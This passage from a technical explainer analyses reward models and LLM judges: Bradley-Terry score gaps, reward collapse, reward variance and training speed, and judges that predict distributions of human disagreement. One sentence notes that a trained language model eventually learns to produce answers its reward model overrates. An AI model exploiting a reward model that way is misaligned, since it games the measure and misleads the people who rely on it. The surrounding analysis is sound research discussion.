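loss = −*p* · ln P − (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − P)

and it is lowest when P equals *p*, which gives

best gap = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

| Share of people who prefer A | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gap | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no finite value |

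The score gap between A and B measures how consistently people prefer A, not how much better A is. If A differs from B only in a corrected typo, nearly everyone may choose A. People may prefer a brilliant but divisive story to a dull one only 60% of the time, which would make the gap less than a tenth as large.

When response A always beats response B, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss slightly. For a single pair, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 (ln 10). A penalty on large gaps stops this growth, but the penalty's strength then determines the size of the gap. If developers add (strength ÷ 2) · gap² to the loss, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.6 at a strength of 0.1, 3.4 at 0.01 and 5.2 at 0.001.

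Pairs with a unanimous winner are common, since many datasets keep only one label per pair. A real network cannot widen each pair's reward gap separately, because all its rewards depend on the same weights. Developers also usually stop training early. In their HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models for a single pass through the data because further passes caused overfitting. Their label cleaning, described earlier, raised agreement among annotators from a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.489 to 0.878. More consistent labels should produce wider gaps, even though the answers are unchanged.

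### Pooling rewards from different prompts

Because each prompt can have its own constant, a pooled distribution of rewards can have the wrong number of peaks. Here are invented rewards for two prompts with four answers each:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters per prompt | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | two peaks |
| The same, with 2 added to prompt 2 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | flat from 0 to 6 |
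| One cluster per prompt | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | one peak |
| The same, with 6 added to prompt 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | two peaks |

The additions hide two real clusters in the second row and create two false ones in the fourth. Neither change affects the Bradley-Terry loss.

Subtracting each prompt's average before pooling removes the constants but can cause the same problem. If one prompt has three good answers and one bad one, with rewards of 4, 4, 4 and 0, subtracting the average gives 1, 1, 1 and −3. A prompt with one good answer and three bad ones gives 3, −1, −1 and −1. Pooled, the eight values form a single broad hump around 0, although the good and bad answers to each prompt are 4 points apart. Plotting each prompt separately is safer.

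A reward from a model trained on pairwise comparisons can mean little on its own. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave the answers in RewardBench's pairs rewards from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The model started from a reward model trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4, but pairwise training did not constrain its rewards to that scale. The researchers also extrapolated its weights beyond their trained values, which may have widened the range.

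### Reward collapse

Ranking losses can do more than leave the distribution open. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, found that late in training they can give every prompt the same distribution of rewards, whatever the prompt asks. Their theorem has four conditions:

- every prompt has the same number of answers, fully ranked from best to worst;
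- rewards must lie between 0 and 1;
- all prompts use the same loss function;
- the model is flexible enough, and trained for long enough, to fit the rankings almost perfectly.

Under these conditions, the loss for a prompt depends only on the rewards of its best answer, its second-best answer and so on, not on the prompt's text. The minimisation problem is therefore the same for every prompt, and so is the solution.

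With four answers per prompt, the solution for the Bradley-Terry loss is easy to calculate. It depends on how much room the rewards have:

| Allowed range | Best answer | Second | Third | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the narrow range, the largest gaps between scores reduce the loss most, so training pushes the scores to the two ends. In the wider range, making large gaps larger reduces the loss only slightly, and the scores spread out almost evenly. Both patterns are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

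Song and colleagues contrast two prompts. One asks for the capital of New Zealand, so its answers should get either high or low rewards. The other asks for a short story about the writer's best friend, so its rewards should vary continuously. No single distribution suits both. Two clusters would erase differences among the stories, while an even spread would give different rewards to equally correct answers of "Wellington". Two equal clusters would also be wrong for the factual prompt if three of four answers were correct, because one correct answer would get a 0.

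Song and colleagues propose changing the loss function to suit the prompt. A loss that falls in proportion to the gap between two answers' scores drives the scores of the better half of the answers to 1 and the rest to 0, while a loss that heavily penalizes small gaps spreads the scores out. In experiments with two small language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, prompt-dependent losses greatly reduced the collapse.

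Someone still has to decide which prompts are open-ended, and the proportional loss always splits the answers in half, however many are correct. For factual prompts, it would be simpler to stop making people rank equally correct answers. If every training pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, any loss that rewards larger score gaps will push all the correct answers to the top of the range and all the incorrect ones to the bottom.

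Full collapse is unlikely in a typical reward model because its rewards have no fixed limits and its training stops well before a perfect fit. The theorem is more useful as a warning that longer training can make the reward distribution less informative, even as it improves the fit to the rankings.

### Two clusters of rewards for mathematics answers

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) reports a pattern that looks quite different, with the rewards for each question forming two clusters. The researchers generated 1,024 answers to each of nine randomly chosen questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and scored them with the reward model of Tülu 3, an open family of language models. They fitted the two clusters with two bell curves of different means and widths, and saw the same pattern with all three reward models they used.

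They suspect that the Bradley-Terry objective is responsible, because it tries to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. But it separates them only within each pair, and an answer preferred over a worse one can be rejected for a better one. Over many such pairs, the rewards can form a continuous range, as in the four-answer example where rewards can range from 0 to 4. The objective creates two clusters by itself only under special conditions, such as a tight limit on the rewards.

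A simpler explanation is that answers to these problems are either right or wrong. If annotators nearly always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and choose almost at random between two right answers or two wrong ones, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with a large score gap between the groups and a gap close to zero within them. The two clusters of scores would then come from the annotators' labels.

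Faria and Smith trained one of the other reward models on pairs of answers they had selected by checking them against the correct solutions. Both explanations predict two clusters of scores for this model, so it cannot help to decide between them. The Tülu reward model is more informative because it learned from general preference data.

Results elsewhere in the paper suggest that the Tülu model's rewards do not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the most common of 1,024 final answers solved 86.3% of the GSM8K problems, while choosing the answer with the highest reward solved only 74.3%. So in at least 12% of the problems, the highest reward went to a wrong answer even though the right one was the most common.

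This can happen even if most right answers are in the upper cluster. Faria and Smith point out that when the clusters differ in width, the wider one supplies the most extreme rewards. Suppose that 80% of answers are right, with an average reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Number of answers sampled | Highest reward of a right answer, on average | Highest reward of a wrong answer, on average |
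|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The answer with the highest reward is usually right among 10 samples but usually wrong among 1,024. Faria and Smith observed a similar reversal with their own mathematics reward model. As the number of samples grew, choosing the answer with the highest reward gave better results at first and then worse ones.

The right-or-wrong explanation is still the more plausible of the two, but it needs a direct test. Faria and Smith could mark each answer in the histograms as right or wrong. They could also look at questions that the language model always answers correctly, where the lower cluster should disappear if the right-or-wrong explanation holds. Two clusters on open-ended writing prompts would instead favour Faria and Smith's own explanation. Fitting two bell curves is not a test, because two bell curves of equal size and width form two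 peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A developer who wants rewards on a fixed scale can train on ratings instead. Comparing the two approaches fairly is difficult because most datasets contain only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues therefore collected both kinds for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

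They trained every reward model from the same version of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters. The regression models learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. The Bradley-Terry models came in three versions. If *m* is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and σ turns a gap into a probability as in the formula above, their losses are

- ordinary: −ln σ(gap)
- with a margin: −ln σ(gap − *m*)
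- scaled: −*m* · ln σ(gap)

Suppose the reward model scores the better answer 1 point higher, and people called that answer much better. The loss is 0.31 for the ordinary version, 2.13 for the version with a margin and 0.94 for the scaled version. The margin makes the model widen the gap between the scores until it reflects the strength of the preference. Scaling sets no target for the gap but gives strong preferences more influence on training.

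| Reward model | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons were practically equal, given that sampling error alone is about half a point with 2,985 test pairs and that the researchers chose each model's final version partly by its RewardBench score. Training a model to reflect the strength of a preference in the gap between two responses' scores did not improve its ranking, so a model with more meaningful score gaps is not necessarily more accurate.

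The regression and Bradley-Terry models ranked answers about equally well, but their scores were on very different scales. Regression scores usually stayed between 0 and 4 and kept the meaning of the ratings, although squared error tends to shrink scores toward the mean. A developer can use them to discard every answer that scores below 3. With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer can only keep the best of several answers to the same prompt.

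Comparisons also contain information that ratings don't. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. This probably explains why training on both kinds of label worked best. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a regression model further on comparisons derived from the ratings, it scored 92.9, no better than before.

### An ordinal reward model with good and bad regions

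*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to get a fixed scale from comparisons. Its reward model gives each answer probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, read from the language model as described earlier. The probability that people prefer answer A is the probability that a digit drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

P(A preferred) = sum over *k* of P(A gets *k*) × P(B gets less than *k*)

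If answer A is equally likely to score 6 or 7, and answer B is equally likely to score 5 or 6, then the probability P that A scores higher than B is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. For each pair, training raises the probability that the preferred answer scores higher.

The limits of the scale stop the gap between the two scores from growing forever, but the comparisons still do not determine where on the scale the scores should fall. The loss is zero whether the model is certain of a 5 for A and a 4 for B, a 9 and an 8, or a 2 and a 1. The prompt's criteria and the language model's existing associations with the digits presumably anchor the scores. Even without further help, the 32-billion-parameter version generally scored good answers above 5 and bad answers below 5.

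The researchers then added labels of good, normal or bad to the training answers. Bad answers belong in the region from 1 to 3, normal ones from 4 to 6 and good ones from 7 to 9. For a good answer paired with a bad one, the simplest version of this tuning replaces the probability above with

P(good answer gets 7 to 9) × P(bad answer gets 1 to 3)

Scores of 5 and 4 now have a very high loss, even though they are in the right order. Within a region, however, this formula does not favor a 9 over a 7. The final version, called Region Flooding Tuning, enlarges the set of score combinations that count as correct, so that widening the gap between the two answers' scores lowers the loss again.

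For the test, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The tuned model scored the good ones from 7 to 9 and the bad ones from 1 to 3. The paper describes this as a more human-aligned distribution, but there was no distribution of human scores to compare it with. The tuning had already taught the model where to score clearly good and clearly bad answers. The test included no middling answers, so it cannot show whether the model would score those near the ends of the scale too.

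Other results give some support to the new scale. On RewardBench, the tuning cut the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%, after the researchers grouped the digits into the three regions. The tuning had a smaller effect on ranking, changing the average score over four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the model's size. The score rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness, where the quality labels were probably most reliable. Most of those labels came from an AI system, and people made only simple corrections.

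When the researchers used the most likely digit instead of the expected value over the whole digit distribution, performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

### Why spread affects the speed of training

When developers use a reward model to train another model, a narrow distribution can be harmful even if the ranking is perfect. The usual methods, as described earlier, favour answers with above-average rewards. In the simplest case, where each possible answer has its own adjustable weight,

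change in an answer's weight ∝ probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

If a model writes two answers equally often and their rewards are 0 and 1, the changes are proportional to ±0.25. If the rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, the changes are proportional to ±0.05, so the first training step is five times smaller.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this to real language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the answers that the model being trained would give to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

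(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to the answers' true quality as well as to the reward. Accuracy does not help, because a reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to write.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true quality. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but separated the answers less. All the reward models had the same overall scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

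| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of Pythia's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version improved Pythia's answers much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, even though ArmoRM was the measure of true quality. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificially compressed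 one strongly affects them.

High variance is not enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model they tested. Training with it raised its rewards the most, but the true quality of the answers did not rise accordingly, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. Even a fairly accurate reward model can eventually do harm, because with enough training the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The initial advantage of a high-variance reward model may therefore not last.

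Reward variance also depends on the model being trained. A reward model may separate a weak model's mixed answers well but give nearly the same reward to everything a stronger model writes. In the second experiment, the best reward model differed from one language model to another, so a benchmark with a fixed set of answers cannot identify the best choice for all of them.

Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating good answers from bad ones any better relative to the rest of the scale. This is why Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale first. In practice, the multiplication still matters, because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

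new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect here either, but widening the gaps between them does. With λ at 0.5, a gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by 7.4, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 55. A Bradley-Terry model may have wider gaps only because its developers trained it for longer, but it will still move the language model further from its starting point unless they also raise λ. Faria and Smith sample from this distribution instead of training toward it. They tuned the equivalent of λ for each reward model and chose 1 for their own and 0.5 for Tülu's.

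The spread of a model's rewards doesn't matter when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, however close together its rewards are.

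## Texts on which human raters disagree

Reward models and LLM judges usually give a text one number, even when people are sharply divided about it. Suppose that 24 people rate a poem from 1 to 5, and that half give it a 1 and half a 5:

| Judge's score | Average squared error | Average absolute error | People who gave that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

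If 12 raters give a text a 1 and 12 give it a 5, a score of 3 minimises squared error, although no rater gave it. Every score from 1 to 5 has the same mean absolute error. The most common rating is no better as a target, because one more rater can decide it. A 25th rating of 1 or 5 would make that score the most common, but would move the mean only to 2.92 or 3.08.

A judge that returns the mean rating also gives this poem the same score as a poem that all 24 people found mediocre. The two poems differ only in how their individual ratings are distributed.

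### Answers with 25 ratings each

Most datasets have too few ratings per text to show such a split. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 15 answers from language models to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people rated every answer from 1 to 5. The study also collected 25 judgments on each of ten pairs of answers per prompt.

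One study compared average human ratings of answers with three kinds of score: perplexity from 56 language models (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model), rewards from six reward models, and ratings from four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. All three correlated less well with the human ratings on answers of similar quality, and on the answers that annotators disagreed about most, than on the full set. Pairwise judgments showed the same two drops, and other ways of choosing the subsets gave similar results.

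Jiang and colleagues worry mainly about training. If people on average like several different answers equally, but a reward model scores one higher, training will push a language model toward that one.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, however, because answers of similar quality leave less variation to detect. If the judge's errors stay the same size, then

*r* in the subset = *r* · *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² · *u*²)

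where *u* is the standard deviation of the human averages in the subset divided by that in the full set. With *u* at 0.5, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28, although the judge is exactly as good as before.

The researchers used entropy to select the answers that divided people. Entropy is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all five scores, which gives an average of 3, and it cannot be high when the average is near 1 or 5. The most divisive answers are therefore likely to have similar average ratings. These averages are also less precise. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.3 if their standard deviation is 1.5, compared with 0.1 if it is 0.5.

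For pairs, the researchers used a different measure:

disagreement = 1 − (size of the larger camp + half the number of ties) ÷ number of annotators

Disagreement is 0.5, the highest possible value, if 12 people prefer the first answer, 12 prefer the second and one declares a tie. It is also 0.5 if all 25 declare a tie, so the pairs with high disagreement can include some that everyone considered equally good.

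A human baseline would help separate these effects from a weakness in the judges. The baseline could be the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of the other 24, calculated on the full set and on each subset. If that correlation fell as much as the judges' did, the judges would have no special difficulty with divisive answers.

### How far judges are from the human spread

A more direct test compares a judge's digit distribution with all the human ratings of the same text. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) did this on 14 sets of human labels, for material that included summaries, conversations, code and moral dilemmas. Its four judges were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

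They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so, unlike Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never infinite. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no score in common. A judge that put all its probability on a 5 for the poem would be 0.46 from the poem's human ratings. The untrained judges were on average 0.49 to 0.57 from the human ratings.

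Some of that distance has a cause other than failing to predict disagreement. The experts nearly always gave the SummEval summaries a 5 for factual consistency, but Qwen2.5-7B put its probability on the wrong scores, and the resulting distance of 0.772 was one of its largest. Recalibrating its output cut the distance to 0.209.

Lyu and colleagues then tested several ways of training a judge on the individual human ratings. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

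| Method | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.565 |
| Best recalibration of the judge's output | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on rating distributions | 0.338 |
| Correction using the text's own human ratings | 0.179 |

The last row is a diagnostic, because a judge would not normally have those ratings. Human-Residual Steering, the paper's own method, adds a small correction to the judge's internal activations at one layer without changing its weights. A trained formula computes the correction from the activations and the original score probabilities, and the remaining layers then produce new probabilities.

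For ordered scales, the training loss is the ranked probability score:

loss for one rating = sum over *k* of (P(score ≤ *k*) − *I*)²

where *I* is 1 if the rating is at or below *k*, and 0 otherwise. On the poem, a judge that is certain of a 3 has an average loss of 2.0. Spreading the probability evenly over the five scores lowers the loss to 1.2, and putting half on 1 and half on 5 lowers it to 1.0, the minimum. Unlike squared error on a single score, this loss rewards a judge for reporting the split.

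For the fine-tuning row, Lyu and colleagues used the method of *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*. An earlier version of that paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), describes the loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human and judge distributions, which are disturbed slightly during training to make the judge more robust. Fine-tuning changed 10.1 million parameters, about 88 times as many as steering. Lyu and colleagues also tested a recalibration method that Steindl and colleagues published in September 2026. It reached 0.449, and a variant reached 0.396, both worse than the best older method.

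Training on distributions also raised the average rank correlation between the judge's expected score and the mean human rating from 0.449 to 0.579 across the 11 sets with ordered ratings. On two datasets where people rated a tenth of the items, adding the steered judge's predictions made estimates as precise as 38% to 39% more human ratings would have.

The judges may have made these gains by learning how people usually score a given kind of text, rather than which texts divide people. The best evidence on this comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Recalibration reduced the distance from the human ratings from 0.371 to 0.214. Steering, which uses the judge's internal activations, reduced it to 0.198, so the activations added little.

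With only a few raters, even a perfect judge would miss the recorded distribution. Suppose the population is split evenly over a poem, but only three people rate it. They would split two to one 75% of the time and all agree 25%. A judge that reported the true split would have a Jensen-Shannon distance (using natural logarithms) of 0.12 from the recorded ratings in the first case and 0.46 in the second, or 0.21 on average.

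Having the judge reason at length is unlikely to solve the problem. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning brought models' distributions closer to human distributions overall, but mainly determined which option ranked first. The content of the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model's existing tendencies accounted for over 80% of the variation in how well it ranked the options.

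Using many judges does not reproduce the range of human opinion either. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 judges on material in eight languages from two Indian benchmarks. For a fair comparison, they measured each judge and a held-out person against the same average of two raters. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement among people. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer. Combining the judges brought the result closer to the judges' shared view than to the human view.

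### When one rater could defend two answers

Ratings can also differ when raters hold the same view. If ten people all think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or harmless, and each must choose one label, they may split five to five. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish forced choice, where a rater must pick one label, from response sets, where a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

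An invented example shows how forced choice can favour the wrong judge. The first three columns of figures give the share of raters, or of a judge's runs, that consider each response set correct for one comment:

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | "Toxic" when forced to choose | "Toxic" is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Judge A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
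| Judge B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

People who accept either label choose "toxic" half the time, while judge A always chooses "not toxic". Judge A therefore seems to disagree with the majority, even though its response sets (the labels it marks as acceptable for each text) match the human ones exactly. Judge B seems perfect but never marks both labels as acceptable.

Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the mistake, since people and judge B would both keep choosing "toxic" 55% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task specifies what raters should do when several labels fit, for example by choosing a "maybe" option.

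They instead ask both people and judges for response sets. For each label, they calculate the share of raters who included it, then compare the human and judge shares using mean squared error. In the example, people include "toxic" 70% of the time and "not toxic" 60% of the time. Judge A has no error, and judge B is 15 percentage points too low on both labels.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. For rating the toxicity of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's.

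That ranking depends on accepting response sets as the right target. Guerdan and colleagues argue for response sets because they let whoever uses the judge decide how to treat borderline cases. One moderator may want to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, and another only those that are clearly toxic. A weakness of response sets is that raters may differ in how readily they call a label reasonable.

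The same argument applies to training on rating distributions. If raters had to choose a single label, part of the spread that a judge learns may come from arbitrary choices between labels that the same rater would accept. Guerdan and colleagues warn that Jensen-Shannon comparisons based on such forced choices are unreliable for this reason.

### A reward model that outputs a distribution

Some reward models already return a distribution, but its shape is often fixed. A model that predicts a bell curve would give the divisive poem a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which makes 3 the most likely reward. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, because it can produce a distribution of any shape.

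A language model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed, first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then learns to remove noise from ratings. During training, the researchers mix each known rating with random noise:

noisy rating = √*a* × rating + √(1 − *a*) × noise

Here *a* ranges from near 0, where almost none of the rating remains, to near 1, where almost all of it remains. The network receives the noisy rating, the noise level and the list of numbers for the text, and learns to predict the noise by minimising squared error. To score a new answer, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps, which gives one reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of rewards.

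Squared error does not force these rewards to the middle, as it would for a single score. Suppose that the poem's ratings are rescaled to −1 and 1. The best estimate of the original rating, given a noisy value *x*, is

tanh(√*a* · *x* ÷ (1 − *a*))

For a noisy value of 0.5, the estimate is 0.17 when *a* is 0.1 and almost exactly 1 when *a* is 0.9. Early steps therefore leave the reward unsettled, and later steps pull it toward −1 or 1. The random start determines which, so about half the runs end near each value.

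Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and another on 273,000 pairs of answers in which people or models had preferred one. The pairs have no ratings, so the researchers invented target scores for the two answers, one point apart and centred on zero, and added a Bradley-Terry loss.

Neither version necessarily learns how people disagree. Each training example has one target per attribute, so a score distribution can have several peaks only if similar-looking answers have different targets. The raters may have disagreed about those answers, or the language model may have failed to capture a real difference between them. In the version trained on pairs, answers that win half their comparisons have targets of 0.5 and −0.5, so two peaks there could come from these invented targets alone.

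### What the diffusion rewards achieve

On five benchmarks, one of which reports two scores, the diffusion models did about as well as other reward models that output distributions. The last column leaves out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and is calculated from the published scores:

| Reward model | Output | Average | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | one number per attribute, combined | 62.3 | 61.9 |
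| QRM, 8B | fixed set of quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| URM | bell curve | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion, trained on pairs | samples | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | one number | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The lead over QRM comes entirely from RMB. Skywork-Reward-V2, which outputs a single number, scored far higher than all the others, although its developers used much more data. The paper also states that the version trained on ratings beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, but in its own results that version scored 58.6, below GPT-4o at 59.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.8.

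To compare the rewards with human disagreement, Wang and colleagues used answers from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The baseline here gives every answer the same distribution, that of human ratings in general. Lower figures are better:

| Ratings | Distribution | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
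| Helpfulness | Same for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was clearly better on Wasserstein distance, which depends heavily on predicting the general level of each answer's ratings. On the other two measures, it was slightly better for helpfulness and slightly worse for correctness. It had therefore learned more about how good each answer was than about the exact shape of the distribution of human ratings.

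Wang and colleagues also report that 28% of the helpfulness ratings formed separated clusters, and they take this as evidence that human preferences have several peaks. With only a few ratings, however, a gap can easily appear by chance. Suppose raters give the scores 0 to 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a distribution with a single peak. At least one score between two used ones will then be unused 40% of the time with three ratings and 35% of the time with five.

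The model's own rewards formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. The rewards therefore contain some information about disagreement, but they often form separate clusters even when people nearly agree.

In the paper's most direct illustration of a score distribution with several peaks, Wang and colleagues drew 100 scores for a single answer from each of three reward models. The diffusion model's scores fell into several separate groups, ArmoRM gave the same score every time, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes out a verdict, produced a single narrow peak. The researchers call this evidence qualitative. They show no human ratings of the answer, so the peaks may or may not match real divisions of opinion among people.

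The spread still helped identify unreliable decisions. Accuracy on RMB rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points when the 30% of decisions with the most overlap between the competing rewards were left out. An ordinary reward model could also be used to leave out decisions where the answers score nearly the same, so a fair test would compare the gain with that of this simpler rule.

When every decision counted, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean reward raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 points. This method also penalizes disagreement as if it were a defect. The divisive poem would score 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, below a poem that everyone rated 2.5.

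### Is the human spread noise or information?

One argument for averaging raters' scores is that raters make mistakes. They misread texts, lose concentration and overlook flaws. If their errors are independent, averaging removes most of them. A judge trained to reproduce individual ratings would learn the errors too.

The best support for this view is that discussion narrowed most of the large disagreements among the LMCA experts. If one rater overlooked a premise and changes the rating once a colleague points it out, the original gap came from the oversight rather than a difference in standards. The rating after discussion is the better target, and a judge can reach it only by detecting the premise without help.

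There is also a practical argument for averaging the ratings. A school has to give an essay one grade, and a developer has to choose which answer to show, even if the raters genuinely disagree. The mean gives them a single score that weights every rater equally.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement that comes from different perspectives rather than error. Adding raters would not remove this disagreement. With 1,000 readers instead of 24, the poem's average of 3 would be more precise, but it would still be a score that no reader thought the poem deserved.

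Carelessness does not seem to explain all the disagreement among raters. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments per pair of answers, the annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases but took opposite sides on which answer was better overall in 46%. Careless raters should have disagreed about both questions. This evidence is limited, however, because even careless raters will agree about harmlessness if most of the answers are obviously harmless.

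Averaging can also lead to worse choices. Suppose half of the readers give poem A a 5 and poem B a 1, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives poem C a 3.1. If a system must show everyone the same poem and chooses by average score, it will pick C, because A and B each average 3. A system that can show different poems to different readers could get a 5 from everyone by showing each reader whichever of A and B they prefer. Because A and B have the same score distribution, even a judge that predicted both distributions perfectly could not make that choice without also knowing which readers prefer which poem.

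The LMCA discussions are not conclusive evidence about disagreements over texts such as poems. The experts were judging whether critiques succeeded, which can depend on a premise that someone overlooked. People who dislike a poem may not have missed anything comparable. Raters can also agree after discussion because some defer to others, which the LMCA instructions tried to prevent.

A simple way to separate lasting differences between people from noise is to have the same people rate the same texts again after they have forgotten their first ratings. If the spread in ratings of one text is the same both times, the correlation between the two sets estimates the share of the variance in that text's ratings that comes from lasting differences. For the poem, whose ratings have a variance of 4, a correlation of 0.9 would mean that 3.6 comes from lasting differences, and a correlation of 0 would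 mean that all of it is noise.

Consistent differences between raters can come from strictness, taste or error. A rater who scores everything a point lower than others is stricter, and subtracting that rater's average removes the difference. A rater who consistently prefers plain poems to ornate ones has a different standard, and a judge meant to predict what readers will think should preserve that difference. When the judge is meant to check whether a critique refutes a position, a consistent difference may be a repeated mistake, and the raters' reasons matter more than how many of them hold each view.
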